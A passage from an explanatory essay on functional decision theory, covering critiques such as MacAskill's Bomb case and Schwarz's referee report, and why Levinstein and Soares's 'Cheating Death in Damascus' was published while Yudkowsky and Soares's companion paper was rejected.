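One commenter answered that the two calculators are equivalent once you relabel their outputs, and that the agent can use whichever labelling matters for her problem. If she says "one box" and a simulation of her says "une boîte", she knows that the two outputs correspond. Demski argued that anyone who thinks minds are computations needs facts about computation anyway, for example to say whether an organism is suffering. These replies handle the calculator example reasonably well but don't address the economy example, and Demski concedes that a satisfactory account shouldn't have that consequence.

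Most predictors wouldn't run an exact copy of the agent's procedure anyway. Levinstein and Soares want the output of a decent approximation to vary with that procedure too, but they have no theory of how close the approximation must be. Soares's anonymous correspondent proposed treating both parties as random processes that share some parameters. Soares thought this was general enough if the processes could be any computer program, but pointed out that two agents who model each other can reason in circles, as in matching pennies, where one player wants the two coins to match and the other wants them to differ. MIRI researchers had devised a mathematical tool, the reflective oracle, that guarantees stable beliefs in such games. But they had demonstrated it with CDT agents, partly because they had no general method for computing counterlogicals.

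A footnote in the manuscript suggests that an agent can partly infer these dependencies from her conditional probabilities. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, shows why those probabilities aren't enough. In a variant of the eye-colour case, the predictor looks only at a gene linked to taking both boxes, and an agent who goes by correlations will take one box, using the kind of reasoning FDT was supposed to avoid. The agent needs another measure of how closely two procedures are linked, and Bentham's Bulldog doubts one exists.

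MacAskill also objects that FDT makes rational choice depend on tiny physical differences. He describes a series of Newcomb problems in which a simple physical process gradually becomes more like a predictor. At some point, a tiny change must switch FDT's recommendation from taking two boxes to taking one. Commenters replied that small changes also switch ordinary decisions, such as when a slight rise in price makes a traveller choose a different hotel. But the traveller is almost indifferent between the hotels when she switches.

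FDT could answer MacAskill's objection in the same way if dependence comes in degrees. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box is better whenever it raises the chance of getting the million dollars by more than 0.1 percentage points. As the dependence increased from zero, the agent would therefore become indifferent between the two options before switching to one box. But the objection stands if a process either runs her decision procedure or doesn't, with no degrees in between.

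### Bomb

In MacAskill's best-known case, you are the last person in the universe and must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take that box. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor with an error rate of one in a trillion trillion simulated you and put the bomb in Left if and only if she predicted you would take Right. She left a note saying she predicted you would take Right.

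CDT and EDT both recommend Right. FDT recommends Left, because if your procedure returned "Left", the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and not planted the bomb. MacAskill thinks any plausible theory must recommend the option with the best outcome when you are certain of the outcome of every option, and FDT does not.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* does not discuss cases in which the agent can see the outcome of each act. The agent in its termite case considers possibilities in which her letter never came, but refusing to pay is better for her whether or not she considers them. The paper's formula still implies choosing Left, because setting the output to "Left" makes a bomb extremely unlikely whatever the agent has seen. An FDT theorist could require the agent to hold fixed what she sees, but MIRI considers that the mistake in timeless decision theory.

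Demski accepts the verdict. He argues that we should judge an act by the probabilities that define the problem, before the agent learns which situation she is in. Someone disposed to take Left has a one in 10²⁴ chance of burning and otherwise loses nothing, while someone disposed to take Right almost always loses $100. Taking Left is therefore the better disposition unless burning to death is as bad as losing $10²⁶. Demski compares the unlucky agent to a gambler who loses a bet at a trillion trillion to one in her favour and then complains that it was a bad bet.

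Another commenter noticed that the story leaves out what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty Left box, a real bomb means the predictor made a mistake, and the agent can take Right without affecting the prediction. The case works as MacAskill intends only if the simulation saw a bomb too. Some defenders of FDT then say you can't be sure you aren't the simulation. Bentham's Bulldog replies that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, and that a selfish simulation would have no reason to care what happens to the real person.

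A MIRI staff member who had edited *Cheating Death in Damascus* replied to MacAskill with a less lurid example. A predictor offers to bet $2 against your $1 on a fair coin. Either side can back out after losing, but she will pay only if she predicts that you would have paid. If you are someone who pays after losing, you gain 50 cents a bet on average. Under MacAskill's principle, you should back out after losing, because the coin has already landed and paying would only cost you a dollar. The predictor foresees this, so she never pays when you win.

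This shows that it can be better to be someone who would take Left, and MacAskill can accept that. He suggests using CDT to assess dispositions and acts separately. It might then be right to be a cooperative person, even though defecting is the right act in a particular case. Soares's correspondent had said much the same about the termite letter, and thought that FDT in general was best only before the agent learns anything.

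Soares replied that CDT agents should already want to commit to acting like FDT agents in all problems that begin in the future. But they won't extend the commitment to problems that began in the past, and a blackmailer can exploit that. His example, from his earlier paper with Fallenstein, is a researcher who has already copied an AI system's source code. She can release a virus that would cost her and the system $150 million each, but will do so only if she is confident that the system will pay $100 million to stop it. The system can rewrite itself before she decides. But CDT gives it no reason to become a system that refuses, because she already has the old code, so it pays.

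Soares concedes that no argument would persuade a true CDT agent to act differently in problems that began in its past. He is appealing to people who find CDT's result in these problems intuitively bad and haven't yet settled on a theory. This is reasonable, but many of the same people will find it far worse that FDT requires an agent to burn to death for nothing.

### Does FDT get better results?

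The manuscript's abstract claims that FDT agents "outperform" CDT and EDT agents where there are accurate predictors, and Yudkowsky and Soares emphasize this claim much more in the companion paper. Schwarz replies that which agents do better depends on what one compares. If you have an embarrassing secret and a blackmailer will keep quiet for $1, you do far better by paying. Under FDT you should refuse, because blackmailers who can predict you would then be less likely to target you. FDT agents may well face fewer blackmailers, but among people who are already facing one, CDT agents do better.

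Schwarz also describes a case in which having a child would make you miserable. Your father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, you might not exist, and you would rather exist unhappily than not at all. An FDT agent therefore has the child and ends up worse off than a CDT agent who doesn't. A defender could say that people whose parents reasoned this way are more likely to exist. But you already exist, so the dispute is the same as in Bomb.

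Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the problem at hand. In the 2017 exchange Soares adds that a problem offering a prize for following FDT would be unfair, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds only to what people do. Schwarz points out that causalists won't accept this test, because they think the outcome in Newcomb's problem also depends on what is already in box B, which the agent can't control. The problem counts as fair only if one already accepts the kind of dependence that FDT relies on.

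MacAskill finds several standards for judging decision theories in the companion paper. The most common seems to be how much utility an agent would get over her life by following the theory. By that standard, the best theory depends on the world the agent lives in, since nobody should want to follow FDT in a world where people burn its followers at the stake. Demski offers a more precise standard, expected utility according to the probabilities that define the problem. MacAskill objects that this standard would have you choose an avocado sandwich over a hummus one because you once expected to like it more, even after you had tasted both and found that you prefer hummus.

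Demski has a good answer to that. The standard applies to whole policies, and "eat whichever you turn out to like" scores higher in advance than "eat avocado regardless". He also points out that CDT and EDT agents would often choose FDT for their future selves, while FDT agents would choose to keep FDT. This gives FDT an advantage when choosing which dispositions to have, but the critics deny that this settles how to act.

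Levinstein has since been more neutral about FDT than the paper was. Isaacs and Levinstein wrote in 2024 that any sensible decision theory is "optimal relative to its own sense of optimality". They use FDT to show that one can favour taking one box without managing the news, but they take no position on its "merits or demerits". An undated University of Illinois profile describes Levinstein as a proponent of FDT "on some days". Bentham's Bulldog at first counted Levinstein as the only academic decision theorist who accepts FDT, then added a correction saying that Levinstein doesn't accept it.

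## Why was it hard to publish, and what did MIRI say about it?

Little is on record about how hard it was to publish *Cheating Death in Damascus*. The dates are public, but Soares doesn't seem to have commented publicly on the refereeing, and there is no sign of an earlier rejection.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 March 2017 | MIRI announces the paper |
| 26–28 May 2017 | Formal Epistemology Workshop in Seattle, where the authors present it |
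| August 2019 | Date of the journal manuscript, without the authors' names |
| 25 November 2019 | MIRI reports that The Journal of Philosophy has accepted a revised version |
| May 2020 | The journal prints it in volume 117, issue 5, pages 237–266 |

MIRI reported the acceptance in one sentence of its *November 2019 Newsletter* (2019), adding that the journal had once come second in a vote on the quality of philosophy journals. MIRI did not mention a previous submission in that sentence or in the update it added to its original announcement.

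Two years and eight months passed between the announcement and the acceptance. Ordinary delays could explain the gap, even without a string of rejections. According to Daily Nous' *A Publishing Guide for Graduate Students*, a referee takes about three months on average, and the guide's author has had several papers under review for more than a year. Levinstein and Soares also reworked parts of the paper after the workshop, and neither seems to have said when they first sent it to a journal.

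### What changed between the workshop and the journal

Soares was the first author in 2017, and MIRI still listed Soares first when it announced the acceptance. Levinstein comes first in print, but that order is alphabetical, so it may not reflect who did more of the work.

The largest change to the argument concerns coin-flipping. In Death in Damascus, a traveller who follows Joyce's version of CDT ends her deliberation 50.05% confident that she will stay. In the workshop version of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein assumed that she would then toss a mental coin weighted to match that figure. They acknowledged that neither Joyce nor Arntzenius requires this.

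They defended the assumption by arguing that a traveller's beliefs should be calibrated. If she often finishes deliberating with 50.05% confidence that she will stay, she should stay about 50.05% of those times. If she predictably stayed 90% of the time, she would be ignoring evidence about herself. It is reasonable to expect calibration, but this gives her no reason to toss a coin in particular, because any habit that produced the right frequency would also make her beliefs calibrated.

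By August 2019, the manuscript of *Cheating Death in Damascus* treated the mental coin as an extra option in the story. The authors now argued that the traveller would prefer a coin that matches her final credences, because any other coin would change those credences. In a new footnote, they give the example of a coin with a 60% chance of making her stay, and write that she would then find staying more attractive. This is backwards, because staying would be worth 0.4 × $1,000 = $400 and fleeing would be worth 0.6 × $1,000 − $1 = $599. Their point still holds despite the error, because she is no longer indifferent between the cities. In another new footnote, they add that CDT would still allow her to pay for the journey if she had no coin, and that the Olympus case works either way. The argument therefore relies much less on a rule that the authors had supplied for CDT.

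They also relaxed their account of predictors. In 2017 they wrote that good predictors use the same decision procedure as the agent, or a similar one. In 2019 they treated this as only one way a predictor might work, and argued that a reliable appointment book would depend on the agent's procedure too. They also added the blue-eyed agent in Newcomb's problem. These passages address what FDT recommends when nobody is simulating the agent, a question any careful reader of the workshop version would have asked.

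Another addition covers an agent who isn't sure which diagram of dependence is correct. She maximises

U(a) = Σᵢ Σₛ P(Gᵢ) P(s | doᵢ(FDT(P,G) = a)) u(o[a,s])

Each Gᵢ is a possible diagram, P(Gᵢ) is her credence in it, and doᵢ is the intervention carried out on that diagram. She works out the value of an act on every diagram and averages the results. "Cheating Death in Damascus" never uses this formula, because it takes the diagram in each of its cases to be known. The formula would be useful in Psychopath Button, where an agent might well be unsure whether psychopathy works through her reasoning or bypasses it.

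The 2019 manuscript repeats the workshop version's mistaken figures for Murder Lesion and adds calculations for the termite letter, which contain a small error. MIRI's announcement lists an "asteroids" dilemma among those in the paper, but it was gone by the workshop version.

The abstract of *Cheating Death in Damascus* changed last. In the 2017 and August 2019 versions, the authors wrote that EDT and CDT face "fatal counterexamples", but they dropped the word "fatal" in print. They also cut the closing sentence, where they had conceded that a full account of FDT needs a theory of logical counterfactuals and of similarity between algorithms. They may have made either change at an editor's request or to save space.

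### What people at MIRI said

In a footnote to its March 2017 announcement, MIRI explained that FDT involves fewer philosophical commitments than updateless decision theory, Dai's approach, and is "easier to explain and communicate". MIRI's researchers tended to hold other views more distant from mainstream decision theory, including the view that an agent should choose as if she hadn't yet learned which situation she is in. The paper defends only part of what Soares and Levinstein believed. In a footnote to the workshop version, they say that their favoured version of FDT differs in a few more important ways, which "need not concern us here", and refer readers to Dai's 2009 post.

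People connected with MIRI spoke more freely about academic philosophy in November 2019, the month a philosophy journal accepted "Cheating Death in Damascus". They did so in an online question-and-answer thread, *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA* ("ask me anything"). Shlegeris said that the answers were personal and that nobody else at MIRI had approved them. MIRI then recommended the thread in the newsletter that announced the acceptance.

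One reader was troubled that academic experts seemed sceptical of MIRI's decision theory and asked for an explanation. Shlegeris found the critiques by Schwarz and MacAskill unpersuasive and thought both had missed some of the arguments for FDT, but guessed that Schwarz's complaints that the companion paper neglected earlier literature were "completely legitimate". Shlegeris suggested that academics lacked enthusiasm because they are less interested in which decision theory would have good results if built into an agent.

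Another participant, who had some sympathy for CDT, developed this suggestion. On this view, philosophers want a criterion for rational decisions, while AI researchers want a procedure worth building into a machine. Someone can accept CDT as the criterion and still refuse to build a machine that follows it, since building a different machine may have better effects. The participant pointed out that Yudkowsky and Soares had described the companion paper in its abstract as a study of "normative principles". Philosophers therefore read it as an answer to their own question and criticised it as such.

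A third participant, who defended MIRI's approach, rejected the division. Joyce and Arntzenius had also proposed step-by-step procedures for Death in Damascus, where CDT gave no clear advice, and nobody had accused them of changing the subject. The participant instead blamed MIRI, saying that the companion paper did a poor job of relating itself to other work because its authors were AI researchers who knew the philosophical literature less well. The participant wrote that MIRI "just isn't very good at dialoguing with philosophers" and had too many competing priorities to put enough effort into it.

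These admissions concern the companion paper and MIRI's relations with philosophers in general, so they are not evidence about how The Journal of Philosophy treated Levinstein and Soares.

### The companion paper's rejection

The documented rejection is of the companion paper, *Functional Decision Theory*, by Yudkowsky and Soares. Schwarz refereed it for a philosophy journal and had published an edited version of the report in a blog post by January 2019. He advised the editors to accept a resubmission with major revisions, but the editors rejected it because it still had serious problems after one round of revisions.

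Schwarz thinks that a philosophy paper should make a significant point, be clear, correctly describe how it relates to the existing literature, and support its main claims with coherent arguments. In his view, the companion paper met only the first standard. As his earlier objections to FDT show, he also found its conclusions unconvincing, but he didn't count that against publication because published papers rarely convince him.

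The main complaint about clarity was that Yudkowsky and Soares confused what would happen if the agent took one box with what would happen if FDT recommended taking one box. Suppose both boxes are transparent and the one that might have held a million dollars is empty. If you took only that box, you would get nothing, at least in the ordinary sense of those words. If FDT recommended taking only that box, the predictor would probably have foreseen it and put the million in.

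Schwarz argued that if Yudkowsky and Soares meant the first question, then FDT is just a version of CDT with surprising views about what would happen, and they needed to argue for those views. But he thought they couldn't always have meant it, because their case for refusing to pay a blackmailer depends on situations in which nobody has made a threat, so the agent has nothing to refuse. He advised them to drop the first question and define FDT by the second throughout.

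The report also named two predecessors that the authors had failed to mention: Justin Fisher's "disposition-based decision theory" and Gauthier's book *Morals by Agreement*. Both closely resemble FDT and are motivated by cases like blackmail and the psychological twins.

Schwarz was harshest about the treatment of rival theories, calling the criticisms largely "unoriginal, superficial, or mistaken". Yudkowsky and Soares faulted EDT over simple medical cases, although Ahmed and the philosopher Huw Price had argued that such cases would have to be highly unusual. Yudkowsky and Soares also claimed that an EDT agent who is certain she will do something must do it. Schwarz guessed at their reasoning. If the agent gives every alternative a probability of zero, its expected utility conditional on her choosing it might be undefined, and they perhaps assumed that any defined expected utility beats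 an undefined one. Many philosophers deny the first step, and Schwarz saw no reason to believe the second. For CDT, Yudkowsky and Soares relied on Pearl's comparatively sketchy version and ignored nearly all the more detailed ones.

They also wrote as if the standard theories rested only on intuitions about cases, but defenders of those theories have general arguments too. These include representation theorems, which derive the rule of maximising expected utility from simpler conditions on an agent's preferences. Schwarz wanted to know which of CDT's conditions FDT gives up, though an answer wasn't essential for publication.

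Schwarz said that leading philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions, and that this paper was much less clear and accurate than it could have been. Schwarz denied that the editors had rejected it because its authors were outsiders or because it broke obscure academic conventions, and thought it could probably have been published after a few more rounds of major revisions. This is one referee's account, and the editors haven't given their own. But Shlegeris and the participant who defended MIRI, neither of whom had any reason to side with Schwarz, both conceded the point about earlier literature.

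### Why might one paper succeed and the other fail?

Chance deserves more weight than supporters of either side may want to give it. In a comment on Daily Nous' *Philosophy’s Journal Problem Captured in One Number?* (2025), David Wallace worked out what had happened to 510 articles submitted to a journal in 2022. By April 2024 the journal had accepted 10 (2%), and all but one of the others had been rejected or withdrawn. Good papers get rejected too. Leiter Reports' *Just to put journal submissions in perspective* (2022) describes a paper that the Philosopher's Annual chose as one of the ten best of its year. One top journal had rejected it without sending it to referees, and another had rejected it after asking for revisions, before a third published it. The second rejection resembles what happened to the companion paper.

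Stuart Armstrong, who worked on ideas related to updateless decision theory, had more trouble publishing. Armstrong's "anthropic decision theory" is about how agents should act when they don't know which of several observers they are. Most philosophers ask instead what probabilities such agents should assign. By Armstrong's account, the paper went to seven journals, including Mind, The Philosophical Review and The Journal of Philosophy. Some asked for revisions, and it came close a few times, but all seven eventually rejected it.

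Seven rejections are weaker evidence against a paper than they might seem. If every journal accepted 5% of submissions and decided independently, an average paper would have about a 70% chance of being rejected by all seven. The true figure is probably higher, because referees tend to object to the same flaws.

According to Armstrong, some referees thought the subject unimportant or were committed to the approach based on probabilities, and others disliked Armstrong's explanation of the theory but disagreed about what was wrong with it. Armstrong also conceded that the paper in effect told specialists that their central question was meaningless, without citing the work that might have supported this.

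Levinstein and Soares avoided that mistake. They took Death in Damascus, the random coin, the psychopath button and the murder lesion from the existing literature, and spent several pages on Joyce's solution before criticising it. An editor could see at once which debate the paper belonged to. This is probably a large part of why the paper was accepted, though no editor or referee has confirmed that.

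"Cheating Death in Damascus" also does better by most of the standards in Schwarz's report. It cites Spohn, Meacham and a 1994 article by Gauthier, although it too leaves out Fisher. It uses the termite letter against EDT and explains why this is better than the familiar medical case. It doesn't claim to have a representation theorem. Its formula makes it explicit that the agent supposes a different output of her procedure, although the paper still sometimes treats this as the same as supposing a different act. These strengths were already there in the spring of 2017, so they can't be a response to Schwarz.

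Both papers rely on counterlogicals without a full theory of them, and The Journal of Philosophy still accepted Levinstein and Soares's paper. Different referees might have insisted on such a theory, but unfamiliar premises can't be the whole explanation for the companion paper's failure.

Levinstein's knowledge of the decision theory literature and of what decision theorists expect from a paper probably mattered more than his academic affiliation. He was affiliated with Rutgers and the University of Illinois in 2017, while Yudkowsky and Soares both worked at MIRI. But the authors had removed their names from the 2019 manuscript and blacked out the citations that would have identified them, so a referee who followed the rules would not have been swayed by Levinstein's position. A referee could still have found the workshop version by searching for the title. The anonymity would also have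 given some protection from prejudice against MIRI.

The choice of cases probably helped as well. *Cheating Death in Damascus* presents Newcomb's problem only in its standard version, with an opaque box. The companion paper also includes the version with transparent boxes, where FDT can tell an agent to leave behind $1,000 that she can see, advice that Schwarz called "insane". A sceptic could accept the advice in Levinstein and Soares's paper much more easily. The hardest to accept is to climb Olympus, but the agent in that case can't see where Death is.

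Neither author has said they left out the transparent boxes to please referees. But the omission fits MIRI's stated preference for a version of the theory with fewer commitments. It also means the journal's referees could approve the paper without considering the sort of case MacAskill and Schwarz find most objectionable.

One online commenter with philosophical training thought the paper's acceptance by so selective a journal was enough to show that FDT isn't the work of cranks, but added that Yudkowsky deserves limited credit for a paper written by other people. This commenter had already been impressed that Schwarz, a well-qualified philosopher, considered the companion paper potentially publishable. Before the acceptance, a more sceptical commenter had argued that academic decision theorists who knew MIRI's work were lukewarm about it at best, and that MIRI's circle was more likely to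 be mistaken than the whole profession. The acceptance weakens that argument only a little, since a referee can recommend a paper while thinking its theory wrong, as Schwarz was willing to do.
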